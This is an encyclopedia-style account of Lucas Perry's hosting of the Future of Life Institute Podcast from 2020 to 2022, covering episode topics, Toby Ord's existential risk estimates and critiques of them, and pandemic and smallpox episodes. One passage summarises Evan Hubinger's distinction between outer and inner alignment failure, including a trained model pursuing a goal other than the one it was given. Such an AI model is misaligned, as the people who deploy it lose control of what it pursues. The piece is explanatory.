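# Lucas Perry's hosting of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2020 to 2022

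## The podcast Perry took over and the subjects it covered

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its four areas of concern are artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, and it works on them through grants, public education and advocacy at the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. Filan (2025), who interviews AI safety researchers for another podcast, describes it as one of the oldest and most prominent organisations concerned with AI as a threat to human survival. Ariel Conn hosted FLI's interview show, the Future of Life Institute Podcast, for several years. Lucas Perry took over at the end of 2019 and stayed until March 2022. The present host is Gus Docker (Future of Life Institute, *Gus Docker*).

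Existential risk and AI alignment come up in much of what Perry recorded. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Examples include extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a milder worldwide disaster that humanity might survive. Perry interviewed Ord about these ideas in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020). AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values people want them to pursue.

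Before hosting the podcast, Perry worked at FLI as a project coordinator, according to Long Now Boston's speaker biography *Lucas Perry*. Perry had studied philosophy at Boston College, helped to organise the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, worked on a campaign for divestment from nuclear weapons, and made grants for AI safety research. Perry had also appeared on the podcast as a guest. In one early episode, Conn and Perry discussed nuclear deterrence and "hair-trigger alert", the practice of keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. In February 2018 Conn released an episode on AI and values with Perry and Meia Chita-Tegmark, which is listed under Conn's name in FLI's *Our content* archive.

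That same year Perry began hosting a separate series, the AI Alignment Podcast, in the same feed. The Future of Life Institute counts 29 episodes of it between 2018 and 2020. Early guests included the moral philosopher Peter Singer, who spoke about becoming a moral realist, and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke about machines that learn what people want by cooperating with them. By the autumn of 2019, Perry was an experienced interviewer who had already shown an interest in philosophy.

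### The handover

Perry was already hosting the main show when FLI announced the change of host. Conn's last interview for it, with two researchers who study how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe, came out on 30 September 2019. On 31 October, Perry interviewed Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and FLI co-founder, about Aguirre's book *Cosmological Koans*, which uses Zen riddles to explore modern physics. The next day, Kumar (2019) thanked Conn in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter* and announced that Conn was leaving the role and "will be passing the FLI podcast over to Lucas Perry".

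Conn's episodes continued to appear in the feed for a few more weeks. *Not Cool*, a climate series Conn had started in September, ended on 26 November with an episode featuring the historian of science Naomi Oreskes on why people should trust scientists. A four-minute epilogue followed the next day. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Ariel Conn* biography, Conn was in charge of media and outreach from 2015 to 2019.

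Perry made three more main-show episodes before the end of 2019. Stefan Schubert discussed the psychology of existential risk, the FLI staff talked about their reasons for hope, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke with Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI co-founder, on New Year's Eve. The author archive in the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* credits Perry with all three and with the Aguirre interview. Perry had therefore started hosting in 2019, and 2020 was his first full year.

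### How an episode worked

FLI designed its episode pages to be useful without listening. Each had a summary, a list of topics, a time-stamped outline and usually a transcript. The descriptions from 2020 end with an appeal for donations. Perry also posted at least one transcript to LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers write. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (Perry, 2020) contains his full conversation with the researchers Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah, edited for style and clarity. For that audience the transcript was probably more useful than the audio, since the conversation lasted two hours and twenty-one minutes and covered decision theory, robustness and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe.

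Perry's episodes were longer than Conn's, one of the clearest differences between the two hosts. According to the running times in the Future of Life Institute's feed, the 23 episodes from January to 11 December 2020 lasted between 64 and 141 minutes, with a median of 97. The last 17 interviews of *Not Cool* had a median of 39 minutes, and Conn's final main-show interview lasted 50. Perry gave guests time to set out a whole position, but this made the episodes demanding for listeners.

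Perry knew that the show might not suit everyone. In April 2020, a year after an earlier survey, he asked listeners to fill in another on the introductions, editing, content and choice of topics, explaining that he found the show hard to judge "because I'm so close to it". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not seem to have published listening figures. Kumar (2020), in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, named the most popular episodes of 2019 without saying how many people heard them. FLI's *Latest Episodes* quotes admiring reviews that mention Perry by name, but FLI picked those reviews, so they are poor evidence of what the wider audience thought.

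### Two series become one

At the start of 2020, FLI still distinguished its two podcast series by putting "FLI Podcast" or "AIAP" before each episode title. The series also had separate schedules. When Perry introduced the Future of Life Institute's *Lessons from COVID-19 with Emilia Javorsky and Anthony Aguirre* (2020), a special episode from 9 April, he told listeners that the AI Alignment Podcast and the end-of-month main show would both appear as usual.

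George Church's interview of 15 May 2020 was the last episode with a prefix in its title. From 1 June, when the writer Sam Harris was the guest, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) titled episodes by guest and subject alone. Its episode descriptions kept the name AI Alignment Podcast for five more interviews, including one with the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, which the *FLI September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also listed under the old name. The last of the five was with Andrew Critch on 16 September, and its description in FLI's feed still includes the name.

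By then, outsiders had stopped distinguishing the alignment series from the main podcast. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, listed the Critch interview and two others from the series as episodes of the "Future of Life Podcast" in *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020). FLI appears never to have announced a merger, though it now gives 2020 as the closing date for the alignment series. Because one person was making both shows, the separate name most likely fell out of use without anyone setting an end date.

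### What the episodes were about

The podcast released at least 40 episodes between 16 January 2020 and 26 January 2022, excluding a music-only mix that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put on SoundCloud. The table counts each episode once, by main subject, and its totals are minimums. It draws on the 2020 feed and, for the later months, on three episode lists: one from FLI, one under FLI's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, and one in FLI's *The Future Of Life*.

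| Main subject | 16 January to 11 December 2020 | Later, to 26 January 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: alignment, policy, weapons | 10: Moës and Brown; O'Keefe; Scharre; Shlegeris and Shah; Pinker and Russell; Hubinger; Railton; Gabriel; Critch; Abdalla | 4: Russell and Kallenborn; Yampolskiy; Selman; Shah | 14 |
| Philosophy, mind, religion and personal conduct | 6: Pearce and Gómez Emilsson; Aguirre; Barker and Pearce; Batchelor; Arpa; Carroll | 4: Prendergast; Bach and Aguirre; Berggruen; Chalmers | 10 |
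| Existential risk in general, forecasting, FLI's own work | 3: Ord; de Neufville; Harris | 3: Tegmark and FLI staff; Tallinn; FLI's grants programme | 6 |
| Biology and pandemics | 3: Javorsky and Aguirre; Church; the smallpox award | 0 | 3 |
| Climate and the ozone layer | 1: Wanser | 2: Klare; Solomon and Andersen | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 1: Fihn | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 3: Loeb (twice); Manyika | 3 |

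The *Our content* archive and its earlier entries credit Perry with 19 of the 23 episodes listed for 2020, and the transcript of the de Neufville interview adds a twentieth. For the other three and nearly all the later episodes, FLI's short descriptions name only the guests. Perry was the regular host throughout, and so probably hosted most of these as well.

AI accounts for just over a third of the total. That includes the interviews with Gabriel and the philosopher Peter Railton, who discussed moral theory as it applies to machines. If those two are counted as philosophy instead, AI and philosophy tie at twelve interviews each.

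The AI guests disagreed about where the danger lies. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished two ways alignment can fail. Outer alignment fails when people give a system an objective that leaves out something they care about, which a powerful optimiser can then push to an extreme. Inner alignment fails when the trained model pursues something other than the objective it was given, even if that objective is fine. Critch thought extinction was most likely to result from competition among many companies and AI systems, rather than from any single system. Each harms everyone else, and no company has a commercial reason to deal with the problems that arise between them. If Critch is right, a company could solve both of Hubinger's problems for its own product and the world could still face catastrophe.

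Other AI episodes focused more on policy. Cullen O'Keefe explained the Windfall Clause, a proposal for distributing the extraordinary profits that advanced AI might bring. Mohamed Abdalla compared the way large technology companies fund universities with the methods of the tobacco industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, returned in 2021 with the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

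Only one episode covered forecasting, but it bears on all the risk interviews. Its guest, Robert de Neufville, had finished in the top 2% of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran to test whether anyone could predict world events. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020), he described a mostly simple method. A forecaster finds similar past cases, starts from how often the event happened, and then adjusts. An event that occurred seven times in 50 years, for example, starts at 14% for the coming year. The hard part is judging which past cases are similar, and de Neufville did not know how to teach that except through practice. The tournament also scored forecasters' probabilities with a formula from weather forecasting, so they could learn whether they were any good. De Neufville's group was more accurate 300 days before a question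 was settled than others were at 100 days.

Perry introduced the subject by saying that risk analysis depends on probabilities because people use them to decide where to put their effort. De Neufville's answers were less encouraging on that point than the tournament results might suggest. Scoring forecasts of very unlikely events requires a great many forecasts, and his platform accepted only whole percentages, so anything below half a percent had to be entered as zero. The method has least to offer for one-off events with small and disputed probabilities, which include many of the catastrophes that worry FLI.

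Church, a leading synthetic biologist, weighed the prospect of curing disease and reversing ageing against the danger that the same tools could produce new pathogens. Kelly Wanser of the organisation SilverLining argued for research into cooling the planet by brightening clouds over the sea or putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, and Perry gave time to the case against. Michael Klare said the Pentagon sees climate change as a cause of state collapse and of conflict between great powers. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen, a leader of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, recounted a rare success in which the world averted disaster.

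Buddhism was a less obvious subject for the podcast. In October 2020 Stephen Batchelor, a former monk who teaches a secular form of Buddhism, discussed the traits in human nature that make extinction more likely. He also warned against treating every threat as a problem to solve, which fit awkwardly with the institute's purpose of solving them. The physicist Sean Carroll discussed consciousness and whether the physical world is all there is. In January 2022 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed virtual worlds and the ethics of simulated beings.

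The link between these subjects seems to be a worry that technology grows faster than the wisdom to handle it. FLI's summary of the Church interview ends with that question. According to FLI's outline, Perry's conversation with the investor Nicolas Berggruen starts from a race between the power of technology and "the wisdom with which we manage it". If that is the underlying problem, meditation and Maria Arpa's lessons in nonviolent communication are arguably part of the remedy. But the idea is loose enough to cover almost any subject, and it hardly explains two episodes with the astronomer Avi Loeb on interstellar visitors and unidentified aerial phenomena.

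### Conn's last two years

Conn's record suggests that the podcast already covered more than technological risk before Perry took it over. Of six podcasts in Conn's archive from September 2017 to March 2018, four were about AI, one was about choosing a career that tackles the world's biggest problems, and one was about the risks of future technologies in general. This is a small sample, and the subjects seem even broader in the months that followed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, Conn's guests discussed the possibility of life elsewhere in the universe and what a shared vision of a good future might look like. Kumar's review of 2019 lists nuclear weapons testing, autonomous weapons and effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with limited resources, among the main show's subjects.

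Conn covered climate much more extensively than Perry did. *Not Cool* ran for 27 episodes in three months, while the table lists three episodes on climate and ozone over two years. The series' guests discussed ocean acidification, carbon finance, armed conflict and nuclear winter (the severe global cooling that could follow a nuclear war).

Perry made philosophy of mind, religion and personal conduct a regular part of the main show. They were already part of the alignment series, where he had devoted an episode to consciousness and meaning in May 2019. The main show also took on technical alignment research when the two series merged. Excluding the nine episodes FLI issued under the alignment name, the main show had fourteen episodes in 2020, and only two of them, O'Keefe's and Abdalla's, were about AI.

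## Toby Ord on The Precipice, April 2020

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, just as Covid hit Britain and the United States in force. Perry's interview with Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, followed on 1 April and lasted about seventy minutes. Going by the Future of Life Institute's time-stamped outline, they spent nearly twice as long on why an existential catastrophe would matter as on what might cause one.

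### Power and wisdom

Ord begins with the dangers people have always faced, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Homo sapiens has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if the risk from those dangers were high. At a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long is about two in a billion, while at a risk of one in 10,000 it is 82%. Natural risk must therefore be low, and Ord thinks it is easy to show that the risk is below one in 1,000 per century.

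Nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to threaten its own survival, and Ord thinks the danger has grown since then. He calls the present period "the precipice" and compares humanity to a traveller edging along a narrow cliff ledge, with almost unlimited land beyond it.

Ord takes his explanation from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. Ord defines wisdom as the ability to make good decisions about the long-term future. A typical species lasts about a million years, so he likens humanity, at 200,000 years old, to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into trouble but not yet prudent enough to avoid it. He compares politicians who look two elections ahead to a teenager who plans for the next eight hours.

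It's a good image, though it doesn't show that wisdom has stood still. Ord told Perry that slavery had declined and that concern for animals and the environment had moved from the margins of ethics to the school curriculum within a few decades. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), he conceded that a strict comparison would need "units of wisdom". It is easier to defend the weaker claim that local government is no longer enough to control a weapon once it can do worldwide damage.

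Ord's main example of a close call is from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. US patrol boats were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface with practice depth charges, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew thought the charges were real. The submarine, designed for the Arctic, was overheating in the Caribbean, and men were passing out from the heat and lack of oxygen. Captain Savitsky ordered the crew to fire the torpedo, and the political officer consented. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the flotilla, but this one happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who talked Savitsky out of it.

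President Kennedy had promised a full-scale attack on the Soviet Union in response to any nuclear strike on US forces, so Ord thinks all-out war would probably have followed. But he also says Savitsky might have backed down anyway, and he guesses that humanity would survive even a full nuclear war. Perry said the story had always felt "a little bit unreal" and mentioned that FLI had given Arkhipov's family its annual award.

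### Why it would matter

Ord thinks of humanity's potential as the set of all the futures still open to it. Extinction cuts that set down to one. A permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia that nobody can escape, leaves only a few, all of them bad. Ord sees a reason to help distant generations even if they will be richer and better able to solve their own problems, because they can't undo an existential catastrophe that happens now.

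He then gives several separate reasons to care, and says that a listener needs to accept only one. The most obvious reason is the harm to people alive today, who in almost any realistic scenario would die early and watch the destruction of everything they valued.

The long future is the reason that moves Ord most. Some economists give later events less weight simply because they are later, and he thinks this leads to absurd results. At a discount of 1% a year, an older brother's life matters more than his younger brother's, and something that happens in 10,000 years counts about 21,000 times as much as the same thing in 11,000 years. Ord believes most people rarely think about the far future, rather than actively discounting it.

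Ord also argues that we have duties to the past. Each generation inherits tools, knowledge and institutions from its ancestors, and since nobody can return the favour to the dead, the only way to honour it is to pass the inheritance on. He also applies the idea of virtue to a whole civilisation. A species that gambles its future for short-term gain shows the vices of recklessness and impatience. Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, in which case the loss of that life would have cosmic significance.

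Ord was trying to avoid the more familiar argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else because the future might contain 10^30 people. He admitted that he found it "a bit like a trick", though he couldn't identify the faulty step. The broader set of reasons is more persuasive, but they don't all justify the same amount of effort. Concern for people alive now justifies a lot of work on a one-in-six risk but very little on a one-in-a-billion risk. Under the cosmic and long-future arguments, very small probabilities could still matter enormously.

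### The estimates

Perry's interview contains the figures for natural and present-day risks, and the total. The others in this table come from the book.

| Risk over the next 100 years | Ord's estimate | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Natural risks, mainly supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
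| Naturally arising pandemics (book) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineered pandemics (book) | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unaligned AI (book) | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Other human-made risks (book) | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks (book) | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7** |

The first four rows add up to 0.31 percentage points, less than 2% of the total. Nearly all the risk is in the last four, which mostly concern technologies that do not exist yet or are still developing. Adding all the rows gives 19 percentage points, but this overstates the combined risk because humanity's potential can be destroyed only once. If the risks are independent, the combined figure is about 17.8%, which is consistent with one in six given how heavily Ord rounds.

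The one-in-1,000 figures mostly reflect ignorance. Ord struggled to find a direct route from extreme warming to extinction or permanent collapse. Scientists who model nuclear winter similarly said it would cause mass starvation but probably not extinction. He still counts both as existential risks because nobody has seen changes of that size and speed, so it is hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would come through them.

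He had explained the arithmetic behind his AI estimate a few weeks earlier to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the chance of people building something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20%, which gives 10% overall. Both inputs are judgements, and a reader who doubts either can substitute a different number.

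Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the figures for AI and engineered pandemics are both three times too high, the total risk falls from one in six to about one in ten. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA found even that threefold margin surprisingly precise for events with no precedent. He also wasn't sure whether "unaligned AI" covered only systems that seize power or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

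### Perry as interviewer

Perry enthusiastically called the book "absolutely critical reading" before Ord had spoken. His most useful habit was summarising, and a newcomer could follow the conversation from his summaries alone. After Ord's long answer on reasons to care about existential risk, Perry restated it as four separate arguments: the duties to past generations, the possible rarity of consciousness, the danger to people now alive and the scale of the future.

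Ord had talked mainly about how many people the future might contain, so Perry also asked how good their lives might be, quoting the philosopher David Pearce's hope for thoughts "as beautiful as sunsets". Ord replied that he would trade hundreds of ordinary moments for one of his best, and saw no fundamental reason why people couldn't spend much more of their lives at that level. Some animals see ultraviolet light or sense magnetic fields, which suggests that humans know only a small part of what there is to experience. Digital minds, if they are possible, might run faster or slower at will, or split in two.

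Perry also asked about personal identity. He suggested that people who say "it won't be me, so who cares?" might feel differently if they questioned their ordinary idea of a self. Ord had done little work on this. He was more interested in how much humanity could change and still be humanity, and said he would count "our rightful heirs", including artificial ones, if they could fulfil the same potential.

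When the conversation reached human-made risks, Perry first asked why Ord considered AI the biggest. Ord discussed nuclear war, climate change and the environment, and Perry then skipped AI because he thought listeners would know the arguments. That was reasonable for regular listeners to the alignment series, and it left about four minutes for engineered pandemics. But the interview was recommended to newcomers, and it skipped more than half of the total risk. Perry never challenged any of Ord's estimates. He also asked for a figure for the remaining technological risks, but moved on to solutions when he didn't get one.

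### Engineered disease and the case against the numbers

Natural diseases evolve to spread, which killing the host usually hinders, but someone designing a weapon has no such constraint. Ord described how Ron Fouchier, working in a laboratory below the highest safety level, produced a strain of bird flu that could pass between mammals. Pathogens have escaped even from laboratories at the highest level. Ord was more worried about state weapons programmes. The Soviet Union reportedly made 20 tons of smallpox, and accidental releases of smallpox and anthrax killed civilians.

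The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. Wiblin and colleagues add that it had four employees. Ord wanted governments to give it more money and the power to inspect. He also worried about how quickly techniques spread. University students had reproduced two major advances, CRISPR gene editing and gene drives, within two years. As millions of people gain such abilities, one of them may share the aims of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway.

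In *Exaggerating the risks*, a detailed review of the book's chapter on disease, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues that none of this justifies Ord's figure of one in 30. Sceptical experts already know about laboratory accidents, Soviet stockpiles and cheap biotechnology. Ord needs evidence that someone could make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation for good, and Thorstad finds almost none. One expert on the Soviet programme concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The highest death toll modelled in a thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous was 80 million. Thorstad also disputes that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, and points out that wanting to wouldn't have given the group the means.

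Thorstad had remarked that 10,000 repeats of Covid wouldn't produce one existential catastrophe. One reader replied underneath that the right comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The same reader noted that the estimate runs to 2100, and that nobody can have data on what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Both points are fair, and they show that weak evidence for a high risk isn't strong evidence for a low one. But they don't support an estimate of one in 30, and on that question Thorstad seems to me to be right. The figure is an informed guess, and the published argument doesn't establish it even to within a factor of ten.

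Thorstad (2022) raises a separate objection, accepting Ord's high risk estimates for the sake of argument. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that a high level of risk usually weakens the case for reducing it. The simplest version assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or five centuries' worth if *r* is one in six. Removing this century's risk completely, while leaving later centuries as they are, raises the expected value to *v*/*r*, or six centuries' worth. The gain is one century's worth whatever the value of *r*, rather than an astronomical amount, because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century.

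Ord would reject the assumption of constant risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the precipice can last only a handful of centuries, after which humanity either fails or gets the danger under control. So his argument requires both that risk is high now and that it can later become very low and stay there. Perry and Ord discuss the second claim much less in their interview. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one critic asked whether someone waking in the 41st century should expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. Another replied that a long dangerous period is quite likely if risk tends to rise and fall, or to jump suddenly. Thorstad himself answered that spending on safety would have to cut risk quickly and keep cutting it, and that somebody should explain why it would. This debate doesn't affect Ord's first reason for caring, because people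 alive now would benefit from a safer century even if the next one were no better.

### What Ord has changed since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk to an effective altruism conference, Ord reassessed the four best-known risks. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading well below the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and a funder that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. In 2020 Ord had urged Perry's listeners to press for renewal of New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals. The Biden administration renewed it at the last minute, but it could not be renewed again and was due to expire in early 2026.

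Ord saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, both for better and for worse. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years, yet governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI companies were racing one another, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. The leading systems were now language models rather than the game-playing agents he had in mind when writing the book. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, so the difficulty was now making them care about those values. Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

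Ord's view has changed more on whether anyone should try to slow technology down. In 2020, Perry suggested that slowing the growth of power "seems untenable", and Ord agreed, because if one country held back, others would run ahead. Ord added that few people worked on existential risk, and if they spent their time arguing against technological progress, they would mostly annoy the people they hoped to persuade. "I don't recommend that we try," he said. He thought it better to improve humanity's wisdom, including the international institutions that let countries restrain themselves together.

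FLI later campaigned for this kind of restraint in one field. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI presented the signatories as an unusually broad coalition that included faith leaders and national security staff as well as AI researchers. Neither campaign opposed technology in general, so they don't flatly contradict what Ord told Perry. But his worry about rivals running ahead applies to AI as much as to other technologies.

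By July 2026 Ord was closer to FLI's position. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he backs a moratorium on superintelligence, which he prefers to a pause because a pause suggests that work will restart automatically. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one as the danger becomes easier to see. As a precedent for checking compliance, he cites the Cold War practice of sawing bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. He also thinks campaigners underrate moral persuasion, and gives the example of human cloning, which scientists could have pursued but most decided they didn't want to.

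Some of this was already present in 2020, when Ord wanted institutions that would let countries make a sacrifice together. His willingness to argue publicly for stopping a particular technology is new. He admits that a moratorium could backfire if computing power accumulates and developers wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. He hasn't settled where the limit should be, but the options he mentions are a ceiling on capability, a cap on how much capability can grow each year, and restrictions on the computing power that companies may use to have AI do AI research.

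## Episodes on pandemics and nuclear weapons, 2020 and 2021

Perry recorded a special episode on Covid-19 the day before the Ord interview came out, and the Future of Life Institute released it on 9 April 2020. His guests were two members of the institute's team: Emilia Javorsky, who has a background in medical research, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder. They discussed why so many governments had failed to prepare for a pandemic that epidemiologists had expected for decades.

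### Why governments had not prepared

Aguirre thought people plan for the most likely outcome and avoid thinking about the unlikely, expensive one. He recommended using expected value, the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. If a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in a decade and would cost trillions of dollars, it is worth spending hundreds of billions to prevent it. Useful preparations would have cost far less. Javorsky listed masks, gloves and ventilators, which help in almost any respiratory pandemic and which countries can stockpile before anyone knows what the disease will be.

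It is hard to get anyone to trust the 10% estimate. A policymaker will ask why it isn't 1%, or much less, and Aguirre thought this doubt often becomes a reason to ignore the problem. He had co-founded Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Shortly before Covid appeared, its users gave a 36% chance that, by the end of 2025, a natural pandemic would cause at least 100 million reported infections or 10 million deaths within a year. One successful forecast doesn't prove much, and Aguirre was more interested in whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, which Metaculus could check with its 1,800 live questions.

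Nobody can run that check on the risk that worried him more, an engineered pathogen that could kill a large part of humanity. Aguirre first supposed a 0.01% chance of this over 20 years, then said few people would dispute 0.1% or even 1%. Perry didn't ask where these probabilities came from. If the loss is a quadrillion dollars, the expected cost is between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Either figure supports Aguirre's view that governments should spend billions, but the range is too wide to help much in deciding how many.

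William Foege, who ran the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in the late 1970s and early 1980s, shared the Future of Life Institute's annual award in December 2020 with the late Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov for their work on eradicating smallpox. In the institute's *Future of Life Award 2020* (2020), Foege described a CDC programme that planned a response to every infectious disease someone might use as a weapon and kept staff on 24-hour notice. His successor said such an attack would never happen and closed the programme, so the CDC had to start from scratch after the anthrax attacks that followed 9/11. Foege expected the money for Covid preparedness to disappear in the same way. His experience suggests that better forecasts wouldn't be enough, because a later official can ignore them.

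Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons and laboratory safety at King's College London, was the guest on the Future of Life Institute's *Filippa Lentzos on Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, released on 1 October 2021. She said much government forecasting of future threats was unreliable and too general, which made officials wary of using it. She wanted academics to be more involved, but she also argued that some research meant to prepare for pandemics could cause one.

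### How the smallpox campaign worked

Perry told listeners that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, while Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020) put the toll at 500 million. Both said eradication had saved about 200 million lives, an estimate Perry credited to UNICEF and Axios to FLI.

As Soviet deputy health minister, Zhdanov told the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958 that a joint effort could eradicate smallpox within ten years, and he persuaded his government to donate 25 million doses of vaccine. The WHO had already failed to eradicate yellow fever and malaria, and Foege said some of its staff hoped this attempt would fail too. The speakers disagree about when the WHO accepted the plan. Perry says 1959, Foege 1964 and Zhdanov's stepson 1968. The 1968 date can't be right if, as Foege says, work in West Africa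 began in January 1967.

Shortly before that programme started, Foege faced an outbreak in eastern Nigeria without enough vaccine, since the main supply wasn't due for another month. Local missionaries spoke to each other by radio every evening. Foege joined them, divided up the map and asked each missionary to send runners to the nearby villages. By the next evening he knew which villages had smallpox. His team vaccinated people there, then used the remaining doses in the markets where they thought it might spread next. The outbreak stopped after they had vaccinated less than 7% of the population, although the accepted figure for stopping smallpox was 80%.

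Foege's team called the method surveillance and containment. Surveillance meant finding the virus, which was easier with smallpox than with most diseases because it scars its survivors. Searchers could trace its path by asking people when they got their pockmarks. Containment meant vaccinating everyone around each case. This worked even after the virus had reached a village, because a person vaccinated on the day of exposure was still protected. Eastern Nigeria was free of smallpox in six months. The 20 countries in the West and Central African programme eliminated it in three and a half years, against a target of five.

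India was much harder. In October 1973 Foege's teams tried a six-day search during the low season, and he wrote in their instructions that they should not expect many cases. They found 10,000 new ones in two states. Some colleagues suggested never searching again, but the teams searched every month, and went from questioning teachers and village chiefs to knocking on every door. They left a chalk mark at each house so that inspectors could estimate how many they had missed.

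Containment took longer to improve. Hospitals couldn't take so many patients, so the teams kept them at home and posted guards to make sure visitors were vaccinated before going in. Each house needed four to six guards to cover every shift, and at one point the campaign employed about 100,000 of them. In May 1974 the state of Bihar alone was reporting 1,500 new cases a day, but a year later India had none.

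Foege's strategy wouldn't have worked nearly as well against Covid, which people can spread before they have obvious symptoms. Smallpox was also easier to eradicate because it infects only humans, whereas yellow fever survives in forest primates that nobody can vaccinate. When Perry described the strategy to Zhdanov's stepson, also a virologist, he still thought it best to vaccinate everyone and replied that the Soviet Union had got rid of smallpox by vaccinating every newborn. That is a good plan for a state that can reach every child, but in 1967 Foege didn't have enough vaccine or good enough roads to carry it out.

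### Laboratories, weapons and treaties

Foege and Lentzos both told Perry that the last person to die of smallpox, a photographer in Birmingham, England, caught it from a laboratory on the floor below her workplace. Lentzos also described how foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory through a leaking pipe, and how live smallpox virus was found in a disused closet at the US National Institutes of Health.

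Javorsky complained in April 2020 that discussions of engineered pandemics concentrate on bad actors, even though careless science could also cause one. Aguirre agreed, but said that people take a threat more seriously when there is an enemy behind it, and wondered whether campaigners should keep emphasising bad actors anyway. Perry joked that America might have to declare war on pathogens.

Lentzos had worked with Greg Koblentz of George Mason University to map the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. There were dozens, and the number was rising steeply. About 60% were for public health rather than defence. Most countries with such a laboratory had no system for assessing whether research might endanger health or security, and no international body kept an authoritative count of the laboratories.

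Perry's strongest opinions in the interview were about gain-of-function research, which in this debate means making a dangerous pathogen more dangerous to study it. He called it "one of the most risky things humanity is doing". Lentzos said its supporters want to know which animal viruses might infect people next. She doubted that anyone could pick the right virus out of thousands, and didn't think the benefits justified the risk. But she opposed a complete ban and wanted better national and international oversight, with people other than the scientists and their funders helping to decide which experiments are safe enough. Perry took a harder line than Lentzos, and listeners heard the case for the research only from her, though she disagreed with it.

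Lentzos worried less than Ord did about a lone attacker. She said past bioterrorism had been crude, and the next attack was more likely to cause casualties in single or double digits than in the millions. She was more concerned about states. Around 30 had declared biological defence programmes, and a government with different intentions could use the same equipment and knowledge to attack. She knew of no public evidence that any state had an offensive programme.

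Foege, by contrast, thought a terrorist group was the likelier threat because a state would struggle to protect its own people. Perry had a similar doubt and asked Lentzos why a country would make something that was bound to come back and harm it. She answered that not every agent is contagious; anthrax, for example, doesn't pass from person to person through the air. This explains why a state might want a biological weapon, but one that doesn't spread is also much less likely to cause a global catastrophe.

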